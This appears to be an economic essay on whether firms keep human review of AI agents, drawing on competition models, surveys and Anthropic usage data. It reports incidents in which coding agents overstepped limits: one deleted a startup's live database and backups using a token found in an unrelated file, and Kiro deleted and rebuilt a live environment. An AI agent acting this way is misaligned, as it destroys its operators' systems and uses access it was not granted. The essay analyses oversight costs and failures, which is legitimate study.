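Pinter's numerical example has about a 4% chance of a shared loss that destroys half of output. By the model's formulas, the rise in wages cancels about 6% of the reduction in unauthorised work that each owner expects. But the benefit from lower shared risk is about four times the harm from this wage effect, so firms in the example buy too little verification. The figures are illustrative, and a much smaller shared risk would reverse the result.

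Moving money from computing capacity to verification is a safer improvement than simply buying more verification. If all firms shift a little spending this way, they have less capacity but waste less of it, so useful work would stay about the same if the shared risk did not change. But the agents do less unauthorised work, so the risk falls, which gives them a further reason to do useful work. Under the model's conditions, a small shift raises welfare whenever there is a shared risk and has no first-order effect otherwise.

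Pinter reaches a different conclusion from Catalini and colleagues, partly because they make different assumptions about wages and about who bears the harm. Catalini and colleagues hold wages fixed in their core model and assume that firms bear only part of the harm they cause. In Pinter's model, wages adjust, and owners bear the full loss from their own agents' wasted capacity but not the risk those agents create for other firms.

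The wage effect may also depend on when firms hire. In Pinter's separate analysis of how much AI capacity firms buy, the effect disappears if owners commit to hiring engineers before the agents decide how to use their capacity. The same is probably true of verification, so the argument that firms buy too much verification is weaker for firms with permanent staff than for those that hire engineers project by project.

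## Does competition make firms keep review or drop it?

A firm without rivals can use its profits to cover the loss from keeping a reviewer who costs more than they save, or from going without one who would save it money. Competition makes both mistakes harder to afford. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to erode human oversight, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to keep AI under control.

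### The erosion argument

Kulveit and colleagues write about whole economies, but the part of their argument that concerns companies has roughly five steps:

1. AI systems come to make better and faster decisions than people about matters such as investments and supply chains.
2. A company that hands these decisions to AI therefore does better than one that keeps strict human oversight.
3. Investors and customers favour the more successful company, so the other must follow it or fail.
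4. Closer oversight does not solve the problem, because AI works too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow.
5. Governments react too slowly, and companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence policy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, describes a similar self-reinforcing process. Once AI-run operations set the pace, a company needs more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the systems off eventually costs too much. Nobody has to decide to give up authority, because each step saves time or money.

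The erosion argument depends mainly on step 2, which does not follow from step 1. An agent may choose suppliers better than any purchasing manager and still make mistakes that the manager would catch. The company needs to compare the agent with a reviewer to the same agent without one. Keeping the reviewer is a disadvantage only if review costs the company more than it saves. The argument therefore assumes the pure-cost case, and neither paper estimates what review saves.

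Step 4 has a similar gap. People cannot read everything a fast agent produces, but a company can have them review the tenth of it where mistakes would cost the most money.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If agents stopped improving while they still made serious errors in 5% of reports, the consulting firm in the worked example would keep gaining from review. So far agents have kept improving, which supports the erosion argument. The share of office documents that fell short dropped from 61% with GPT-5 to 15% with GPT-5.5.

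### The normal-technology reply

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They expect market forces to drive the change, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense".

They do not defend strict oversight because, they argue, if a person must approve every action, either the person will start approving without checking or a less safe competitor will win. Kulveit and colleagues agree on this point. The control they have in mind, much of it software, includes audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, limits on what an agent can access, and circuit breakers that stop a system at a preset threshold. Their prediction could come true in a firm where hardly anyone reads the agent's output, so it supports human review only where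 a person catches errors that cheaper controls miss.

The reply also assumes that agents will keep making errors that matter, and that those errors will hurt the firm that deployed the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions, such as American garment factories, meatpacking plants, mines and steamboats, where companies once cut corners on safety because other people suffered the consequences of accidents and customers could not judge the danger. In their account, such races to cut corners end when regulation makes companies bear the consequences.

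Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that markets can reward safety comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads on safety, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. This is a small sample, and Cruise's loss of its licence shows that regulators also played a part. Crashes are also easy to trace to the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with the harms of social media, which are hard to attribute. In that market, competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Consulting involves both kinds of harm. A client can trace an invented citation to the firm that wrote it, but may never learn that a forecast failed because of a careless assumption.

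### What price competition does

Suppose two consulting firms sell the same reports, written by the same agent, but only one has a person review them. Each firm can lower its price to its full cost, including expected losses from errors that reach clients. The table uses the figures from the worked example, including its 5% error rate, and assumes all other costs are $300 per report.

| Firm's share of the loss | Lowest price without review | Lowest price with review |
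|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400 | $359 |
| 30% | $330 | $338 |

If firms bear the whole loss, the reviewing firm can undercut its rival by $41, and the rival has to start reviewing or leave the market. If they bear 30% of it, the firm without a reviewer can undercut the reviewing firm by $8. The gap in each row is the net value of review to the firm. Whether price competition spreads review or removes it therefore depends on whether review pays for the firm.

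A monopolist that bore 30% of the loss could keep its reviewer as a matter of conscience, at a cost of $8 per report. A firm with thin margins and several rivals could not do so for long. Kulveit and colleagues are right that competition takes away this freedom, but it also forces firms to keep review when it is profitable.

Competition can also change the numbers in the formula. If clients can switch firms after a bad report, errors cost the firm more, which raises λ, its share of the loss. Delay also costs the firm more if clients can switch to get a faster report. Clients usually notice a late report sooner than a wrong one, so firms may feel pressure for speed before they feel pressure for accuracy.

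### Cutting the minutes

A firm with faster rivals can keep its reviewer but allow less time for each check. Lijo's search model shows by how much, with one addition. Let δ be the profit the firm loses to faster rivals for each minute of checking, measured in minutes of work. A minute of checking then costs 1 + δ minutes, and the best checking time is

V* = m·ln( q·(λL − k) / (m·(1 + δ)) )

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table uses the earlier figures (q = 10%, m = 5, L = 600 and k = 10). The percentages are the outputs that reach the client with an error.

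| Profit lost per minute of checking (δ) | Firm bears the whole loss | Firm bears 30% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 min (0.85%) | 6.1 min (2.9%) |
| 1 | 8.9 min (1.7%) | 2.7 min (5.9%) |
| 3 | 5.4 min (3.4%) | 0 min (10%) |

This is only an illustration, because δ is an invented figure here. If the client will not open a report before noon, δ may be zero all morning. In the table, facing fast rivals or bearing only a small share of the loss roughly halves a firm's checking time, but the two together end review. A firm that bears the whole loss would stop checking only if δ reached 10.8, compared with 2.4 for a firm that bears 30%.

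Some of this haste benefits nobody. If clients choose whichever firm is quickest, a firm that speeds up only takes clients from other firms. When all firms that bear their own losses cut checking from 12.3 minutes to 8.9, none of them wins any clients, and the extra errors leave each firm 1.5 minutes worse off per output. At δ = 3, the loss is 8 minutes. All the firms would gain from an agreement to check for longer, but each would also gain by breaking it. The loss is smaller where clients benefit from getting work sooner.

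### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a much more extreme contest, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how bad a rival's success would be for a team, from 0 (no worse than its own success) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

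If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e·n), capped at 1. When μ and the enmity e both equal 1, two teams choose 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity leads two teams to choose complete safety. If two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

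In this model, safety slows a team down and never lowers its costs. Its only benefit is a better chance that winning is worth something. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, so a careful team cannot profit from a careless rival's failure. A careful consulting firm, however, may win clients from a competitor caught with invented sources. The model best fits human review when firms compete for a single large contract and errors appear only after the client has chosen.

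Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend the model and find that teams take fewer risks if the winner has promised part of the prize to good causes, because a team then gives up less by losing. A client who divides work among several suppliers might similarly reduce the pressure to skip checks.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each competitor divides its computing budget between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that harms them all. The parameter θ, the "safety tax", measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If competitors quadruple the computing power they use for both, each one's odds of avoiding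 a disaster double when θ is 0 but halve when θ is 2. Cheaper computing therefore makes the race safer when θ is below 1 and more dangerous when it is above 1. A firm whose agents become cheaper to run but no easier to check is in a similar position to a competitor with a high θ.

Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be zero or negative when buyers want only safe systems, as with driverless cars. With a negative θ, spending on performance also makes the system safer, but a competitor still never improves its chance of winning by spending on safety. The model therefore doesn't cover a firm that wins clients because it reviews its work.

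Their results also suggest that a wide lead protects safety. A large enough subsidy to one competitor makes a disaster very unlikely, because a competitor far ahead can be careful and still keep its lead, though a small subsidy can increase the risk. They found these patterns in numerical tests and did not prove them. If the patterns also hold for consulting firms, a dominant firm could keep a slow review process that would ruin one of several equal rivals.

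The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how fast laboratories develop AI when their safety effort is held fixed. In an illustrative scenario, three competing laboratories pass through a dangerous stage of development in 18 months, while a rule binding all of them would extend it to 69 months. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. This result matters for review when errors harm an entire industry or the public. A firm that bears the harm from its own errors can gain from a reviewer whatever its rivals do.

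### When safety lowers a firm's own costs

Unlike the race models, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that AI accidents hurt the firms that use the AI. In the paper, several firms, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots, use one provider's AI model. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Extra safety training makes such accidents rarer, so it lowers the agency's cost per sale.

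Competition then generally raises the firms' safety investment above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with lower costs sells more, partly by taking sales from rivals, and it ignores their loss when deciding how much to invest. For example, if five firms sell fairly close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the amount of safety training halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm invests about 1.5 times as much as would maximise industry profit.

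But more competitors do not necessarily mean more safety. If the provider's own investment is small, going from two firms to five in this example lowers each firm's investment by about 17%, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. Each firm still invests more than the level that is best for the industry, because that level falls even faster.

The AI provider may invest too little in safety because it negotiates a fee with each firm and keeps only part of what its safety work saves them. The firms respond by training more themselves, much as a reviewer in Lijo's model spends longer on a worse agent's work. Tsoy also finds that if the provider and the firms negotiate fees and safety together, dividing the same total liability differently between them changes the fees but not the level of safety.

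How well these results apply to review depends on whether the firm pays a fixed cost or a cost for each output. Safety training is a fixed cost, while a reviewer's time is a cost of each output. The amount of checking that minimizes the cost of an output is the same for a monopolist as for one of five competing firms, unless competition changes the firm's share of the loss or the cost of delay. Tsoy's result applies better to the fixed costs of good review, such as teaching reviewers what to look for or building software that puts a source beside every figure. A firm that makes checking cheaper can take business from its rivals.

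The model shows that competition can favour safety when accidents are costly to the firm that causes them. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about catastrophic errors and about firms that gain enough from AI to drive the others out of business. The model excludes both cases, so it does not refute their argument.

### When clients cannot see the review

Suppose firms bear 30% of the loss and clients pay $20 extra for a reviewed report. A firm that does the review keeps about $12 of this after the $8 net cost of review. A firm that charges the same but sends the report unread keeps all $20, so it can lower its price and take the honest firm's clients. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows.

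Suspicious clients make the problem worse. Review saves the client $49 per report on average, but a client who believes that only one in six "reviewed" reports was read carefully will pay at most about $8 extra for review. That is slightly less than the review costs the firm, so even honest firms stop offering it.

A guarantee can help firms that review their agents' work compete with firms that don't. If a firm promises to cover the client's losses, it bears the full cost of its errors, as in the first row of the price table. It can then offer a guaranteed report for $359 if it reviews properly, while a firm that skips review would need to charge $400. The client doesn't have to monitor the review. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete by insuring and guaranteeing their agents' results. But a guarantee only works if the client can find the errors and the firm can pay for the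 losses.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list inspections, labels and certificates among the remedies for hidden quality. Anyone certifying a firm's review would have to test whether its reviewers catch errors, not just confirm that it employs reviewers.

If a firm drops review and has a scandal, clients who cannot tell firms apart may blame all of them. That firm keeps the whole saving but shares the damage with its rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds the same problem in employment. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the full cost saving but bears only part of the resulting fall in consumer spending. Automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so each has reason to break any voluntary agreement to limit it. An agreement among consulting firms to keep reviewing could fail for the same reason, especially if they could not check on each other.

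Sometimes the firm itself does not know that review has stopped working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can examine and people scrutinize it less. This can happen long before any error gets through, so neither the firm nor its clients have a reason to notice.

### When losses are rare

Rare losses can determine which firms survive, as well as hide the value of review in a firm's records. Suppose an agent makes one $1 million error in every 10,000 outputs, and a firm sells 1,000 outputs a year and bears the whole loss from any error. The average loss is $100 per output. A reviewer who costs $25 per output and catches 70% of these errors saves an average of $70 per output, so review is worth a net $45 per output if repairs and false rejections cost little.

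Yet a firm without review has a 74% chance of getting through three years without such an error. It would then be $75,000 better off than a reviewing rival that also avoided one, and could use the money to cut its prices. If many firms dropped review, it would take almost seven years for half of them to suffer a loss. A reviewing firm that cannot afford to wait may go out of business before its rivals suffer their losses, although its policy has the higher expected profit.

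A firm will not be able to correct the mistake in time from its own records. In this example, review breaks even when the agent makes about one such error in 28,000 outputs. A firm would need about 84 years of work without such an error to be 95% confident that its agent's error rate is lower than that. If 30 similar firms pooled their records, they would expect to find about nine of these errors in three years, enough to show that review is worth its cost.

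Insurance could make the difference visible sooner by turning a rare loss into a regular premium. An insurer that charged only for expected losses would charge $100 per output to a firm without review and $30 to one with it. With the $25 review added, the careful firm would pay $55 per output, less than its competitor from the first year. This requires insurers that cover AI errors and can tell which firms review properly.

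A firm with only $200,000 to lose would not need much patience or insight to drop review. The same reviewer would save it at most $14 per output, less than the $25 fee, because it would go bankrupt and others would bear the rest of the loss. Competition from such firms can drive out better-funded rivals for which review is worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a related danger, that a very large company may do enormous damage before its carelessness puts it out of business.

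Firms may also find it harder to restore review than to drop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and workers stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to replace those skills, even before it can. If training a reviewer costs $60,000 and brings in $10,000 a year, a firm that expects to need reviewers for only five more years will not pay for it. A firm that is too optimistic about future agents will therefore stop training reviewers while the training would still pay for itself. When it decides to restore review after a $1 million error, it may struggle to find anyone who can do the job.

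## What do firms do when they are free to choose?

If a firm pays people to check its agents when it doesn't have to, its managers probably believe the checking is worth the money, and if it stops, they probably believe it isn't. Managers see costs and errors that outsiders don't, so these choices are evidence of whether review is worth paying for at their firm. Some review is compulsory, however, and a firm that complies isn't showing that its managers think the review is worthwhile.

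### Which review is compulsory

The best-known legal duty to provide human oversight is in the EU AI Act. Developers must design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

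This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The delay gives EU firms at least 16 more months in which this law does not require them to keep a reviewer, although EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 2018. Even after the high-risk rules start, they will not cover most client reports and computer code.

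Britain has no equivalent rule for finance. The Mills Review, a report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in retail finance, does not recommend AI-specific regulation, according to Freshfields (2026). Firms remain under the Consumer Duty, which protects customers' interests, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their areas. A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, sets out its expectations for firms that deploy agents.

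Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the regulator would use these existing rules to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). A British bank can therefore choose whether a person approves an agent's actions, but the executive who makes that choice risks their career, so the bank is less free than a software start-up.

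Professional rules and contracts can also take the choice away from firms. A lawyer who signs a court filing is accountable to the judge for its citations, and a client can insist that a partner read every report.

### What firms say about their agents

The fullest official count is a survey of UK financial institutions by the Bank of England and the FCA, reported in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It found that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article. The account adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

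Only about 100 institutions completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% is roughly two firms. The Bank of England's previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 2% of AI uses made decisions fully autonomously. Because the newer figure counts firms rather than uses, the matching percentages don't show that nothing changed between the surveys.

Survey results can depend heavily on how a question is worded. CIO Dive reports a June 2026 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The samples differ, but much of the gap between 93% and 2% is probably due to the difference between some autonomy and a high degree of it. An agent that sorts invoices unsupervised but can't pay them might count toward the 93% but not the 2%.

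Banks are cautious about AI agents, but they don't object to all machines acting alone, since they have let simpler algorithms trade without approval for decades. They may believe that agents make expensive mistakes, or their executives may fear having to answer for those mistakes. Banks could have either reason without thinking their reviewers are good. A global survey of regulators, firms and vendors, summarised by Burges Salmon, concluded that "traditional manual oversight" is a poor fit for AI in financial services.

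Surveys of other industries mostly come from companies with something to sell. The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, in which 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business (Fortune, 2025). In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 75% of leaders agreed that people working with agents create more value than agents alone, yet 61% expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. These answers are compatible if the leaders expect people to stop approving each step but keep setting goals and checking results. Deloitte sells advice on this kind of reorganisation, and respondents could agree with a statement about collaboration without committing their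 firms to anything.

### Two surveys a month apart

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked survey respondents whether their firm lets agents make some changes to live systems with only automated tests and no human review. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their firm already did this or was preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

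Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. The July survey had 108, about 90 of them at such organisations if the proportion was the same. If both samples were random, the true fall would probably be between 6 and 32 percentage points.

But each survey drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so the groups could differ in ways that nobody recorded. Plumb does rule out one explanation for the fall, which is that August's sample contained more people with the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). In both months these buyers were keener on unreviewed changes than respondents as a whole, so their larger share should have raised the figure. Among these buyers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

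The June survey makes a trend look less likely. It covered 157 enterprises, and two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them, according to Machine Learning Times. If that figure has the same base as the others, the shares for June, July and August are 67%, 75% and 56%. The fall from June to August could be chance even if the samples were random, and July may have been an unusual month. VentureBeat's July data also supported the opposite account. According to Renascence, firms whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers were moving faster than others to remove people from deployment decisions.

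Two survey waves a month apart can't establish a trend, especially when a third conflicts with them. The August answers are more useful as a snapshot. Of the organisations with autonomous agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building towards it. A firm that releases low-risk changes without review and reviews the rest is following the formula for the net value of review, so even a figure of 75% would not show that most firms consider review a pure cost.

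### What people do when an agent asks

Surveys record a firm's policy, but requiring human approval does little if people approve everything. AI companies can see what users do, and Anthropic has published the most detail, mainly about its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

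That is plausible, but not every interruption is a correction. In Anthropic's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. People who dislike the product may also stop using it long before their 750th session, so the remaining users would be more trusting.

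The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). If complex tasks go wrong more often, they need more review, but approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. An AI model made these classifications without access to any later review, so the true rate of human involvement may be higher.

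Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether users would catch a dangerous request, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89%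 of the same commands.

Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped six of those 116. Adding a person to the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each request costs 10 cents of a developer's time. Without an automated check, human approval saves money if a dangerous command would cost more than about $740. With the check, it saves money only if a dangerous command would cost more than about $17,500. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, as long as they read those requests more carefully than the testers did.

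The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so people protecting their own company's data would probably do better. Anthropic also benefits if customers leave its agents running longer. Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

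People do pay attention to plans. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Users with more expertise in the subject let the agent take about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. Together with the rejection rates, this suggests that users see checking a plan as worth their time and approving single commands as a waste of it.

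These choices belong to users, however, who usually bear less of the loss from a bad command than their employers do.

### Firms that brought people back

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a live system. The Financial Times reported two months later that Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and that a tool customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions, not the AI, but still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which no law required. Amazon presumably expected the review to cost less than another outage, although it may also have wanted to reassure customers.

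Customer service has had similar reversals, such as Klarna's return to recruiting people. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union said that calls were rising, and in August the bank reversed the decision and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate. These employees answered calls themselves and did not check an agent's answers, so the case is better evidence about how firms measure the effects of AI than about review. The bank also acted under pressure from a union.

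Reversals seem to be common. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports on a survey by Sinch, which sells communications software. In it, 74% of 2,527 senior decision-makers said their company had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. Among companies with the most mature governance, the figure was 81%. Better governance probably doesn't cause more failures, so these companies may notice more of them. But these figures don't show how many companies brought back people, because a company can shut down an agent and replace it with a better one.

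### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-known agent accident of 2026 led less clearly to human review. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds on 24 April. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its credentials didn't work. It chose to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the command to Railway, which hosted the data.

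The founder, Jer Crane, was at his computer at the time, so having a person watch the agent did not prevent the deletion. Requiring his approval first could have prevented it, but only if he had spotted the danger. The volume had the same name in the test and live environments, so a request to delete it could easily have looked harmless.

The rental companies lost reservation records and new customer sign-ups, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then joined the public discussion and helped restore data within an hour, but restoring the business took 30 hours.

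According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent. Railway let a single command delete a volume without confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume, and issued tokens that worked across environments. Of the three fixes, only a confirmation step would involve a person. Separate backups and narrower tokens would have prevented most of the damage at little cost, even if nobody read the agent's commands. The accident shows that an uncaught error can be extremely expensive, but not that human review is the cheapest way to prevent one.

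### Firms that replaced approvals with software

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, after doing the same for its own staff. The company says auto mode's check once stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 computing units and deleting training jobs in progress.

Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of permission requests that they were starting to bypass the checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Without automated checks, these firms might realistically have ended up with no checks at all.

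Other firms moved human review to a later stage. A team at Adobe uses agents to build and test web pages for more than 90 countries, and at Nuro, a self-driving company, agents run experiments overnight. Both firms' agents work without approvals, but engineers receive the finished code changes for review. The firms treat reviewing the result as worthwhile, but not approving each step. Anthropic chose these examples to promote its product, so they are unlikely to include customers who had a bad experience.

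Review can also shrink without anyone deciding to drop it, as happened at the software company where output per developer doubled but capacity for careful review did not keep up.

### What a firm's choice reveals

As an invented example, suppose review is profitable at half of all firms. Suppose also that 90% of those firms keep it, and that 70% of the others keep it too because of the law, habit or fear of blame. Review would then be profitable at 56% of the firms that keep it, only slightly above the 50% for all firms. It would have been profitable at only 25% of the firms that drop it. In this example, a firm's decision to drop review is stronger evidence about whether review is profitable than a decision to keep it, because firms often keep review for reasons other than profit.

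A firm's decision to drop review is weaker evidence against review's value if its managers don't know their agents' error rates, and many apparently don't. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one agent pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within a year. Managers may also check work less carefully for reasons unrelated to error rates. Aquino cites a study in which they were less likely to read a document carefully if they believed that an "AI employee" had produced it.

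The possible motives would leave different traces in a firm's records.

| What the firm does | Possible reason | What its records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps review | It pays | More review where errors cost more, and less after a better agent arrives |
| Keeps review | Fear of blame | A signature on everything, but little time spent reading |
| Keeps review | Habit | The same rule before and after each new agent |
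| Keeps review | Law or contract | A sudden change when the duty starts or ends |
| Drops review | It catches too little | Thorough audits find few costly errors, or mostly ones that reviewers had missed |
| Drops review | Poor measurement | Audits find many more errors than the firm had recorded |
| Drops review | Losses fall on others | The firm knows its error rate, and clients lose more than it does |

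Researchers could use the delayed EU deadline to measure the law's effect by recording how often people review AI decisions, before and after 2 December 2027, in the listed high-risk uses and in similar uses outside the list. If review rose from 70% to 95% in the first group and from 60% to 62% in the second, the law would account for about 23 percentage points of the increase. The 70% would be closer to what firms choose freely, although some would have started reviewing early to prepare for the law.

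A firm could test whether review is worth its cost by sending a random half of its reports through ordinary review, then having a careful auditor check every report before it went out, so that clients faced no extra risk. If agents make errors in 5% of reports and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, about 400 reports in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference in error rates. If agents make errors in only 1% of reports, each half would need about 2,100. A firm that writes 200 reports a year would need four years even at the 5% error rate, so an insurer or trade body that could pool many firms' reports would be better placed to run the experiment.
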